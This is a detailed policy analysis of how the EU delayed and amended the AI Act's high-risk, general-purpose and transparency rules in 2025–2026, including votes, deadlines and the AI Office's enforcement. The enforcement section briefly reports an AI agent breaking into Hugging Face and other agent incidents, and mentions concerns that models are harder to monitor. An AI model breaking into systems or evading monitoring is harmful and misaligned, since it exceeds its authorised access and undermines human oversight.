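The case for delay is much less convincing for the duty to tell applicants that an employer uses a tool to rank them. An employer can do that in one sentence, without a standard or an outside assessor. Because the Commission's guidelines were late, an employer might be unsure whether a borderline tool counts as high-risk, but a tool that ranks job applicants is hardly borderline. The legislators could have kept this duty on its original date, as the data-protection authorities' advice implied, and postponed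 the technical requirements.

The lack of standards also does not justify keeping systems sold during the delay exempt after it ends. In April 2026 BEUC separately opposed extending that exemption. One argument for it is that requiring providers to rebuild products already in use can be expensive and disruptive, and the original Act cites continuity as a reason for sparing existing systems. But Article 111 sets deadlines for other existing products. Existing GPAI models must comply by August 2027, and generators of synthetic content sold before August 2026 must start marking their output by 2 December 2026. Legislators could have set a similar deadline for CV tools sold during the delay, late enough for providers to use the standards first.

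## Choosing a legal way to delay and passing it in time

On 4 July 2025, the day after the letter, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Commission when it would decide whether to stop the clock on the AI Act. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period," and also ruled out a pause, according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He said there was "very little we can do about it" because Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into law and the Commission had to enforce them.

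The signatories had asked the Commission to propose a new law, which only the Commission can do. Regnier explained why it could not suspend the rules itself, but not why it would not propose a delay.

The refusal was also less final than it sounded. Regnier mentioned the simplification bill planned for later that year and said the Commission was willing to discuss when signatories of the Code of Practice would have to follow it. IAPP (2025) reported that another spokesperson had told Euractiv that "all options remain open" for the bill. At Regnier's briefing, a second reporter asked about an interview Virkkunen had given Politico that week. According to the reporter, she had said that the standards would be ready in August, the Commission would then decide on a clock-stop, and companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. The reporter pointed out that nobody expected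 the standards before summer 2026. Regnier answered that they "will be ready when they will be ready" and did not withdraw her promise of a decision.

The Commission had firmly refused to delay the general-purpose AI duties, which were due to apply in four weeks. It had only declined to say that it was considering a delay to the high-risk rules.

### Three ways to delay the rules

The EU could let the rules start on time but enforce them gently, pass a short law that changed only the dates, or put new dates into a larger bill.

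Lenient enforcement was easiest for GPAI models. The Act already gave their providers a year without fines, and the Commission could be lenient informally because it alone supervises them. For high-risk systems, the Commission would have had to persuade authorities in 27 countries to be lenient too. Informal leniency leaves the law unchanged, so a customer could still refuse to buy a CV-screening tool that lacked the CE mark, and a court could still find the provider in breach.

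Austria later proposed a firmer version, recorded in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which compiles remarks by 21 governments. Under it, the high-risk duties would start in August 2026 as planned, but authorities could not impose penalties until later. In the meantime, they could give guidance and ask companies to correct mistakes.

Austria's proposal would have been the best of the three for the job applicant in the earlier example. The employer would have had to tell her about the screening tool in 2026. The cut-off for exempting existing systems would presumably also have stayed at August 2026, because it depends on when the duties start, not when the fines do. But careful companies would have paid to comply without standards, while less careful ones risked not complying. The proposal would also have done little for a biometric provider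 that could not find the outside assessor it needed, since the company could not lawfully sell a new system even if nobody fined it.

The EU had recently used a short law to delay other rules. In February 2025 the Commission proposed two bills on corporate sustainability, one that postponed the rules and one that changed their content. The first became Directive (EU) 2025/794. It gave companies that had not yet begun sustainability reporting two more years, and it postponed by one year the first duties to check supply chains for human-rights and environmental harm. It was in force by mid-April, seven weeks after the proposal, while negotiations on the second bill continued for months. Out-Law News' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that Poland had this model in mind when it suggested a clock-stop for the AI Act.

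The main advantage of a short law is speed, because legislators have little to bargain over. It also gives companies an early answer. Its weakness, which Roland Busch of Siemens identified, is that the duties return unchanged when the pause ends.

A larger bill can settle the dates and the duties together. It also gives legislators who dislike the delay something in return for accepting it. But a dispute over any other part of the bill can hold up the new dates, which is a serious risk when the old deadline is close.

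The Commission proposed its changes to the AI Act separately from its changes to data, privacy and cybersecurity law, so the delay did not have to wait for an agreement on the GDPR. But the AI proposal combined the delay with changes to staff training, registration, the AI Office's powers and several other matters. A bill with only the delay would probably have passed much sooner, since Parliament and the Council had each accepted the new dates by March 2026.

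### From refusal to proposal

The Commission was already considering a delay before the chief executives wrote. PYMNTS cites a May 2025 MLex report that the Commission was looking at a "stop-the-clock" measure. On 6 June Virkkunen told digital ministers that a partial postponement was possible if the compliance tools came late, according to Report's *EU could postpone flagship AI rules, tech chief says* (2025). Roccia's *A view from Brussels* (2025) notes that, around the time of the letter, she said a decision would come by late August.

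August passed without a decision or the standards. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* that the possibility of a delay had left companies in "regulatory limbo" and given opponents of the rules an opening to lobby for changes. By then, no decision was expected before September. A company planning for August 2026 had less than a year left and no reliable start date for the rules.

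On 16 September, Mario Draghi added to the pressure at a conference on the Commission's progress since his competitiveness report. He said the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications" and that the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what. But he wanted to pause the next stage, the high-risk rules, "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Kroet and Genovese, 2025, *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*).

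Draghi's request was narrower than the chief executives', since he did not ask to pause the GPAI duties and seemed fairly satisfied with them. It was also vaguer, because he did not say how long the pause should last or what evidence would end it. It is hard to learn the drawbacks of rules that nobody has to follow. Trials with volunteers or in regulatory sandboxes could provide some evidence, but Draghi did not make the pause depend on them. In his speech (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*), he also favoured "ex post assessment", which means judging AI after it is in use. That would change the Act's design as well as its timetable, because the high-risk rules require checks before sale.

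Six days later, a Commission official, Yvo Volman, told a Parliament committee, "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act." The word "overall" meant that he did not rule out a partial pause, though Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) presented his statement as a rejection of any pause. According to IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting* (2025), Politico was reporting at about the same time that the Commission was considering pausing enforcement of the high-risk rules for six or twelve months.

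Support for a delay was also growing among national governments. At a meeting in June, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he was "very open" to longer deadlines (Table.Media, *AI Act*, 2025). Spain was more cautious, warning at the same meeting that simplification must not become deregulation (Bertuzzi, *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, 2025). In October the leaders of all the member states asked the Commission for more simplification bills, including on digital rules. On 18 November, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, Germany and France called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed its amendment the next day.

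The Commission changed its public answer on the high-risk rules within four and a half months. Its underlying position changed less, because Virkkunen had linked a delay to late standards since June, and by November it was clear that the standards would not be ready in time. Its position on the GPAI duties did not change.

### The conditional mechanism

The Commission did not propose a fixed pause. In the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the start of the high-risk rules depended on whether companies had the tools to comply. It would have worked in three steps:

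1. The Commission checks whether adequate support for the high-risk requirements is available. This could include harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines.
2. It adopts a formal decision confirming that the support is adequate.
3. The rules start six months after the decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems.

Each group also had a latest date, on which its rules would start even if the Commission had confirmed nothing. The start dates were therefore:

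Annex III = the earlier of (confirmation + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

Annex I = the earlier of (confirmation + 12 months) and 2 August 2028

Suppose the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the support was adequate. The CV tool's provider would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, three months before the latest date. The surgical device's maker would have had until 1 March 2028, five months before its latest date. Other confirmation dates would have given these results:

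| Commission confirms on | Annex III rules start | Annex I rules start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (latest date) | 1 July 2028 |
| Never | 2 December 2027 (latest date) | 2 August 2028 (latest date) |

A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to the CV tool, and one after 2 August 2027 would have made no difference to the device.

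The law firm Kennedys points out in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that only the Commission's decision, not the publication of the standards, would have started the countdown. This gave the Commission some flexibility, since it could have acted on guidelines if one standard was badly delayed. It also meant companies would have had to predict both when the standards would arrive and when the Commission would find them adequate.

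The mechanism had an advantage for the people the rules protect, because the rules would have applied sooner if the standards had been ready early. The latest possible start dates also limited the risk, raised by Poland's Dariusz Standerski, that companies might draft standards slowly to postpone the rules. Companies could have gained some months that way, but not the indefinite delay that the DIGITAL SME Alliance's proposal would have allowed.

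Its main weakness was short notice. At the start of 2027, the CV firm would not have known whether its duties began that summer or in December. Six months was also half the time Virkkunen had reportedly promised companies in July, and half what Pouget and colleagues think providers should ideally have. A small firm that had to build a quality management system might have needed to start before the confirmation, in which case the mechanism would have given it little extra certainty.

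The mechanism also did not guarantee that companies would have standards. If the standards were still missing on 2 December 2027, the CV firm would have had to comply without them, just as it would have in August 2026.

### Why fixed dates replaced it

In its proposal, the Commission defended the lack of an impact assessment by writing that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Within four months, both the Council and Parliament's committees had chosen a different option, which kept the two latest dates and removed the possibility of an earlier start.

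Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2026, had already made this change in the draft it sent to governments on 18 February. Denmark, Estonia, Ireland and Sweden supported fixed dates in their comments, and Hungary agreed with the new deadlines. Germany accepted the Commission's reasoning about standards but thought the mechanism "risks adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty". If the mechanism stayed in the law, Germany wanted clear criteria for what counted as adequate and a bigger role for member states in the decision, since their authorities would do most of the enforcement.

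Germany preferred a shorter extension of 12 months for both groups. This would have moved the Annex I date to 2 August 2028, the date legislators adopted, and the Annex III date to 2 August 2027, four months earlier than the adopted date.

Outside the institutions, opinion did not divide neatly between large and small companies or between business and its critics. Niestadt records these positions:

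| Organisation | Whom it represents | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA Europe | Mainly large technology companies | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| SMEunited | Small and medium-sized businesses | Dates linked to standards and official guidance |
| Connect Europe and GSMA | Telecoms companies | A start one year after the standards are in place |
| European Economic and Social Committee | Employers, workers and other groups, as an official EU adviser | Dates linked to standards |

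SMEunited had good reason to want the link, because small companies are the least able to work out the requirements on their own. But under the Commission's version, the requirements could take effect early if the standards were ready early, and no later than the latest dates even if the standards were late. For a company that wanted as much time as possible, fixed dates were therefore at least as good, whenever the standards arrived.

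Legislators probably chose fixed dates because they were simple and gave companies certainty, which governments valued. The proposal also already included these dates as the latest possible start, so legislators did not have to negotiate new ones. By February 2026 the standards were so late that a much earlier start looked unlikely, which made it easier to give up the link between the start date and the standards.

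The change made the longest delay that the Commission had proposed the only possible one, so job applicants and patients lost the chance of earlier protection. Under the Commission's version, a confirmation on 1 March 2027 would have given applicants the protections three months sooner and patients five months sooner.

It also removed a source of pressure on the Commission, which no longer has to formally decide whether companies have what they need. Estonia wanted the law to require the Commission to provide standards, specifications and guidelines before the new deadlines. Denmark noticed that the draft seemed to postpone the Commission's own overdue guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, and wanted them at least six months before the rules applied. The adopted law is weaker: under recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the Commission "should ensure" that support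 is in place "in due time", but a recital explains a law and does not create a duty that a company could enforce.

Some governments also wanted more time to meet their own deadlines. Germany, which had missed the deadline for naming its authorities, asked for a later one, or at least a period in which the Commission would not begin legal proceedings against late countries. Ireland wanted legislators to consider this. Italy and Hungary asked to postpone the deadline for setting up regulatory sandboxes, and legislators postponed it.

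Other governments tried to limit the delay. Spain proposed requiring every high-risk system already on the market to comply by 2 August 2030, even if its design never changed, which would have ended the exemption for existing systems. Spain called the change "highly desirable" but not a red line, and the final law does not include it.

Poland had promoted a clock-stop in June 2025, but it drew a red line at giving existing generators of synthetic content six more months to mark their output, arguing that deepfakes threatened elections. Belgium, Greece, Spain and Austria objected too. Poland's two positions are consistent, because it had wanted to postpone only the rules that depended on missing tools. Germany pointed out, however, that the code of practice on marking was also late. Parliament's negotiators proposed three months, and the two sides settled on four.

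### Passing the law before 2 August 2026

Parliament and the Council both had to approve the proposal before the old Annex III date. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, led the work in Parliament. McNamara had told an IAPP event in 2025 that a delay was acceptable but a long one could deprive the Act of "the momentum it needs to work".

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. Parliament's two responsible committees adopted theirs on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, and the full Parliament then approved it so that the trilogue could begin. Both sides proposed the same dates for the high-risk rules, and both wanted to ban AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent.

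Finland had warned in February about adding new bans. It did not want anything in the bill that would push adoption closer to August, because companies and public bodies needed to know well in advance which rules would apply to them. Belgium supported a ban but did not want it to slow the bill down. A different addition eventually delayed the bill.

At the time, the Act's high-risk requirements applied directly to products such as medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment, alongside each product's own safety law. Parliament proposed moving all of these products to the separate list already used for cars and aircraft, so that the requirements would apply through the product laws instead. The Council's position included no comparable change, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

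This mattered more to the maker of the surgical device than a few months' delay, because it would decide which law the device's AI had to satisfy. Several business organisations had argued in March that product laws should handle AI in the sectors those laws already covered, to avoid overlapping duties. The organisation representing Europe's doctors wanted medical devices to stay under the AI Act, and feared that moving them could leave patients without the Act's safeguards.

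The negotiators had hoped to finish on 28 April but could not agree on the product laws, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. With three months left, companies still could not rely on the dates, even though neither side disputed them. A law that changed only the dates would have avoided this risk.

Negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). Parliament got the change it wanted for machinery but not for the other products. For those, the Commission can limit AI Act requirements that overlap with equally protective requirements in product law. Member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May and Parliament's committees on 2 June.

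The full Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the votes by political group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
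| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Members without a group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The three groups to the right of the European People's Party cast 135 of the 174 abstentions, and they mostly thought the bill did too little, not that it weakened the Act too much. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Piotr Müller, a Polish conservative, said his group would abstain because the law did not go far enough in simplifying the rules and supporting AI. The Patriots had also tried to have Parliament reject the deal, but lost by 468 votes to 135.

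The Greens and the Left objected for the opposite reason. They saw no need to reopen the AI Act and accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail", but they welcomed the ban on "nudification" apps. Most of the Left voted against the bill, but most Greens voted for it, so not every vote for the bill showed support for the delay. The ban may have won over some Greens, although the bill would have passed easily without them.

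French members were unusually reluctant to support the bill. Only 7 of the 73 who voted did so, compared with 66 of 90 Germans, even though both governments had called for a delay. Much of the French delegation belongs to the Patriots, but *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that French liberals and socialists largely abstained too.

The Council adopted the law on 29 June, according to its *Voting result* (2026). A page from Parliament's research service gives 29 May, which cannot be right because Parliament had not yet voted. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) says it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have started.

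An EU regulation enters into force on the twentieth day after publication unless it sets another date. In this case that would have been 13 August, eleven days after the old rules were due to start. The legislators therefore chose the third day after publication, citing the "imminent" start of those rules.

The amendment took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with seven weeks for the sustainability delay. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the AI bill changed much more than dates. In spring 2026, before the amendment was in force, A&O Shearman was still telling companies that the safest course was to plan for 2 August 2026. A provider that followed this advice may have spent much of the money that the delay was supposed to save.

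### If the law had come late

With the three-day clause, the last safe publication date was 30 July. If legislators had missed it, the high-risk rules for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August as written. The Annex I rules were not due to start until a year later.

The consequences for a CV-software firm would have depended on when it launched its tool. A tool already on the market could have stayed there under the exemption for existing systems. A new tool launched on 3 August would have needed a conformity assessment, full documentation and registration, all without harmonised standards. If the amendment had entered into force in September, the firm would have had to follow the rules for a few weeks and then been exempt until December 2027.

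Fines in those weeks were unlikely because most countries had still not named both required authorities, and an authority would have had little reason to open a case over duties that were about to be delayed. Honest companies would still have had to choose between postponing a launch and knowingly breaking the law. Biometric providers would have had the most difficulty because they needed an outside assessor.

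Legislators could have tried to backdate the delay. The EU's Court of Justice allows retroactive laws only in exceptional cases, when the law's purpose requires it and people's legitimate expectations are respected. Backdating the delay to spare companies a few weeks of duties might well have met that test, but nobody could have been sure.

### How much the letter changed

The letter's signatories asked for a delay in July 2025, and the Commission proposed one in November. A delay to the high-risk rules would probably have happened even without the letter. The Commission was already discussing one in May, and several governments had raised the idea by June. The standards were then not ready by their new deadline in August, which would have created a problem for the Commission even if no company had complained.

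The proposal's design also suggests influences other than the letter. The Commission tied the delay to missing standards, as Virkkunen and Poland had done, whereas the chief executives had asked for a pause of fixed length. Legislators later chose fixed dates, but the governments that explained this choice cited legal certainty, which CCIA Europe and others had also argued for. The Commission never proposed delaying the GPAI duties, which was the letter's most distinctive request.

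American pressure is a competing explanation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries whose laws target American technology companies. The Commission replied that regulating its own market was its sovereign right. The threat may have made the Commission more willing to compromise, but the proposal was a poor response to the threat because the duties for GPAI models, which fall most heavily on American developers, stayed on schedule.

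Official accounts do not mention the letter. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), traces the law to Draghi's report, a report by former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta and a 2024 declaration by EU leaders in Budapest. The Commission's proposal refers to its consultations, including a call for evidence that drew 513 responses. This omission is only weak evidence against the letter's influence, since institutions rarely credit lobbying. In responses to the call for evidence, several business groups also asked for later dates, and some signatories may have made the same case in private meetings.

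The letter most plausibly affected the politics of the delay. Before July, public calls for a delay had come mainly from governments, trade associations, American business and a small group of start-ups. The letter added the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, which made it harder to dismiss a delay as something only American companies wanted. Reporters used it to press the Commission the next day, and Kroet and Genovese still cited it in their coverage of Draghi's speech in September. It may have helped keep the delay under discussion over the summer, when the Commission had put off its decision. None of the published documents shows that the letter changed the date or content of the proposal.

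## Comparing the delay granted with the pause requested

The chief executives asked for a two-year delay to the high-risk and GPAI duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the duties for Annex III systems by sixteen months and those for Annex I systems by twelve, but did not delay those for GPAI models.

| Duties | Start date in July 2025 | Start date after a two-year pause | Start date now in law | Months gained |
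|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2025 | 0 |
| Annex III high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 16 |
| Annex I high-risk systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2028 | 12 |

The Annex I row depends on how one reads the letter, because the signatories wrote about "high-risk AI systems" without mentioning that the rules for these systems had two start dates. The more natural reading is that they meant both dates, in which case the maker of the surgical device got half of the requested time. If they meant only the earlier date, the maker got a one-year delay that the signatories had not requested.

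The provider of the CV tool got a delay two-thirds as long as the two-year pause the chief executives requested. Under the mid-2025 forecasts, this would have given it more than a year to work with most of the standards before its duties began, but the standards have since fallen further behind schedule.

Device makers did get the full two years in one respect, because the cut-off for exempting existing devices moved from August 2026 to August 2028. The 2030 deadline for systems that public authorities use was already in the 2024 text, although Cooley lists it as a further extension.

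### Why the GPAI duties stayed on schedule

By November 2025, when the Commission proposed its amendment, the GPAI duties had applied for three and a half months, so a pause would have suspended rules that companies were already supposed to follow. The signatories' reason for a pause also no longer applied, because the Code of Practice had been published.

The legislators did not explain why they kept the date for general-purpose AI (GPAI), but their reasons for postponing the other two dates do not apply to it. They cite delays in standards, guidance and the setting up of national authorities in recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's amendment. GPAI providers had the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines, and they answer to the AI Office, which already existed.

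The amendment slightly changed the Code's legal position. The Commission could previously approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. Now it only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Providers can still rely on an adequate code to show compliance, so this makes little practical difference to Mistral.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the GPAI duties. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. It can also impose fines up to the same maximum as for breaches of the high-risk rules. Writing for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Office can make a provider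 withdraw a model from the market.

These powers arrived just after an incident of the kind they are meant for. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and criticised Europe's silence. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the original Act, urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

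Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

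Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models, which she did not name, had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal enquiries. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

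Judging by the copyright requests, the year without fines seems to have worked much like the pause the signatories wanted, at least for some companies. The duty to publish a summary had applied for a year, but the Commission still had to ask them for it. Some may still have time, since providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also been involved in incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) had already described the AI Office as investigating both companies, but the only steps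 reported by early December were requests for information. Constantin adds that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, so it is unclear whether the questions could lead to fines.

If the Commission had granted the full pause, the GPAI duties would not have begun until August 2027. The Commission could still have asked OpenAI about Hugging Face, but this part of the Act would not have obliged OpenAI to answer. So far, keeping the original date has mainly given the Commission a right to information, and nobody can yet show that it has made a model safer.

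The AI Office may struggle to do much more with its current staff. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for another 38 to handle enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants early enforcement, argued that such a small office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. Fining one of them could also cause political trouble, because most are American. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under another digital law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

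In autumn 2026 three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders asking for nearly the opposite of what the chief executives wanted. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow up its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers report, such as their computing use, because the strictest duties depend largely on the providers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they argued that these measures would benefit European companies. That is plausible for a company that buys models and needs to trust them, but less so for Mistral, which has to comply with the same rules as its larger rivals.

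### Transparency duties with a short extension

The legislators kept the original date of 2 August 2026 for the transparency duties on chatbots, deepfakes and synthetic content, with one exception. Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output in machine-readable form. ElevenLabs and Black Forest Labs could therefore gain four months for their existing products, compared with 24 under a broad reading of the letter. A generator launched after 2 August had to mark its output from launch. Companies that publish deepfakes got no extension, but they did not have to label those they made before August.

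Companies had more help with these duties than with the high-risk ones. More than 180 organisations signed a code of practice on marking and labelling, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) also describes official guidelines and a set of icons that companies may use.

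Critics doubt that labels will achieve much. A chatbot need not identify itself when it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI, but Desara Dushi of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel called "obviousness" a vague concept. Deepfakes in evidently satirical or artistic works are subject to lighter rules, but Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab told Soares that a joke may stop being obvious once someone reposts it elsewhere. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank Interface, added that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a machine. Two more years would not have answered these objections, because they concern the rules themselves.

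Enforcement may be a bigger weakness at first. The AI Office supervises chatbots and generators whose provider also made the underlying model. National authorities supervise most others, and many countries were late to name them.

### Simpler rules

It is harder to judge whether the signatories got the simplification they wanted, because their letter named no rules to change. The amendment changed the rules on staff training, registration, smaller companies and machinery, and it gave the AI Office more to supervise.

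The Commission had proposed ending companies' duty to train staff in AI, and this accounted for more than half of its estimated savings. The legislators kept a weaker version of the duty. Employers must "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

An employer could perhaps meet the training duty with a short video, which would not prepare a recruiter to notice that a CV tool is ranking people badly. The legislators argued in recital 8 of the amendment that a strict duty did not suit every company and was a particular burden on small ones. Employers will also have to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but only from December 2027. Because the training duty remains, companies will probably save less than the Commission estimated.

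The signatories got very little on registration. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in the EU database. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement, but Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council refused and only shortened the form. The provider no longer has to summarise its reasons for claiming the exemption or list the countries where it sells the system.

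The summary of reasons was arguably the most useful part of the entry for outsiders. Without it, a journalist or a rejected applicant can see which exemption a provider claims but not why. Authorities can still request the full assessment, which the provider must write before it sells the system. But they have to suspect a problem first, and a public summary could have helped outsiders find one. The Commission had expected almost no savings even from ending registration altogether, so shortening the form could save little.

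#### Relief for smaller companies

Start-ups could save the most from the change to the quality management system, their largest compliance cost. All small and medium-sized companies, not just the smallest, can now use a simplified version if they have no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. This condition generally excludes a start-up if a large industrial company owns a quarter of it, though EU rules treat venture capital funds more leniently.

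Companies just above the size limit also benefit. They may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. For most breaches, their maximum fine is now the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, as it already was for smaller firms.

A small company can still do a lot of harm, since a ten-person firm may sell a CV tool that ranks as many applicants as one from SAP. The legislators therefore required the simplified system to give the same level of protection. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that smaller companies still have to meet many of the same substantive requirements. How much they save will depend on guidelines that the Commission has to write, and the amendment sets no deadline for them.

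#### Machinery and other products

Parliament's change for machinery goes furthest. The Act's high-risk requirements will not apply directly to industrial robots. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Robot makers will then follow one law instead of two, which addresses the signatories' complaint about "overlapping" rules.

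The Commission may be late with the new machinery requirements, as it was with its guidelines on high-risk systems. To avoid a gap, the legislators set the deadline for the date on which the Annex I rules start for other products. They also let manufacturers rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery law has its own. But if the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's requirements will not apply instead, because machinery is no longer on the list of products to which they apply directly. Parliament or the Council could also block the new requirements by objecting within two months.

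The surgical device stays under both the AI Act and medical-device law. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which overlapping AI Act requirements to limit, so the maker should know a year in advance which duties remain. The maker may also find an assessor more easily, because a body that already checks medical devices can apply for approval under both laws at once where device law provides for it.

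The legislators also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software that only makes a lift more efficient or convenient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. This is one of the few changes that could exempt a product from the high-risk duties altogether. The failure test limits how far a provider can avoid those duties by describing a safety function as a convenience.

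#### One supervisor for some companies

The amendment makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The same applies to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in some areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts and medical devices.

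Mistral benefits because it can deal with one authority in Brussels when it builds a product on its own model. Mirakl's Hugo Weber had complained about 27 countries interpreting the Act differently, but a company that builds on someone else's model will still answer to national authorities. Two CV tools that do the same job could therefore have different supervisors.

National authorities might object that they are closer to the people a system harms. They can ask the AI Office to act, and it must tell them within four months whether it will. For these systems, the Office can inspect premises, seal records and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. It is less certain whether it has enough staff to use these powers. The amendment provides for "adequate resources", but the amount depends on the EU budget.

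Weber's other complaint was that nobody could say what counts as a "substantial modification". The legislators left that definition unchanged but specified what the original supplier must give a company that becomes a provider by modifying its system, including documentation, known limitations and access for testing. A supplier that refuses now risks a fine, but it can avoid the duty by stating in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

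#### Sensitive data and bias tests

Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to the companies that use those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. The maker of a CV tool can also use such data now, before it has any duty under the Act to test for bias.

Letting more companies use very private information to correct bias could help job applicants during the delay, but more companies will then handle that information. The Commission had proposed a looser test, but Parliament and the Council insisted that the data be strictly necessary, so a company must first show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

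### Bans that the signatories did not request

The legislators also made the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Breaches are subject to the Act's highest fines.

The ban covers "nudification" apps, but it can also cover a general image generator. A provider breaks it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, so an accidental result does not count.

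Some of the letter's signatories therefore ended up with a new duty. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and Freepik and Photoroom, which offer tools for creating and editing pictures, must have safeguards in any product that could otherwise produce this material. Examples include filters, training the model to refuse certain requests, and a way to report misuse. Cooley notes that existing products got no exemption. Companies had about four months between the amendment's entry into force and the start of the ban.

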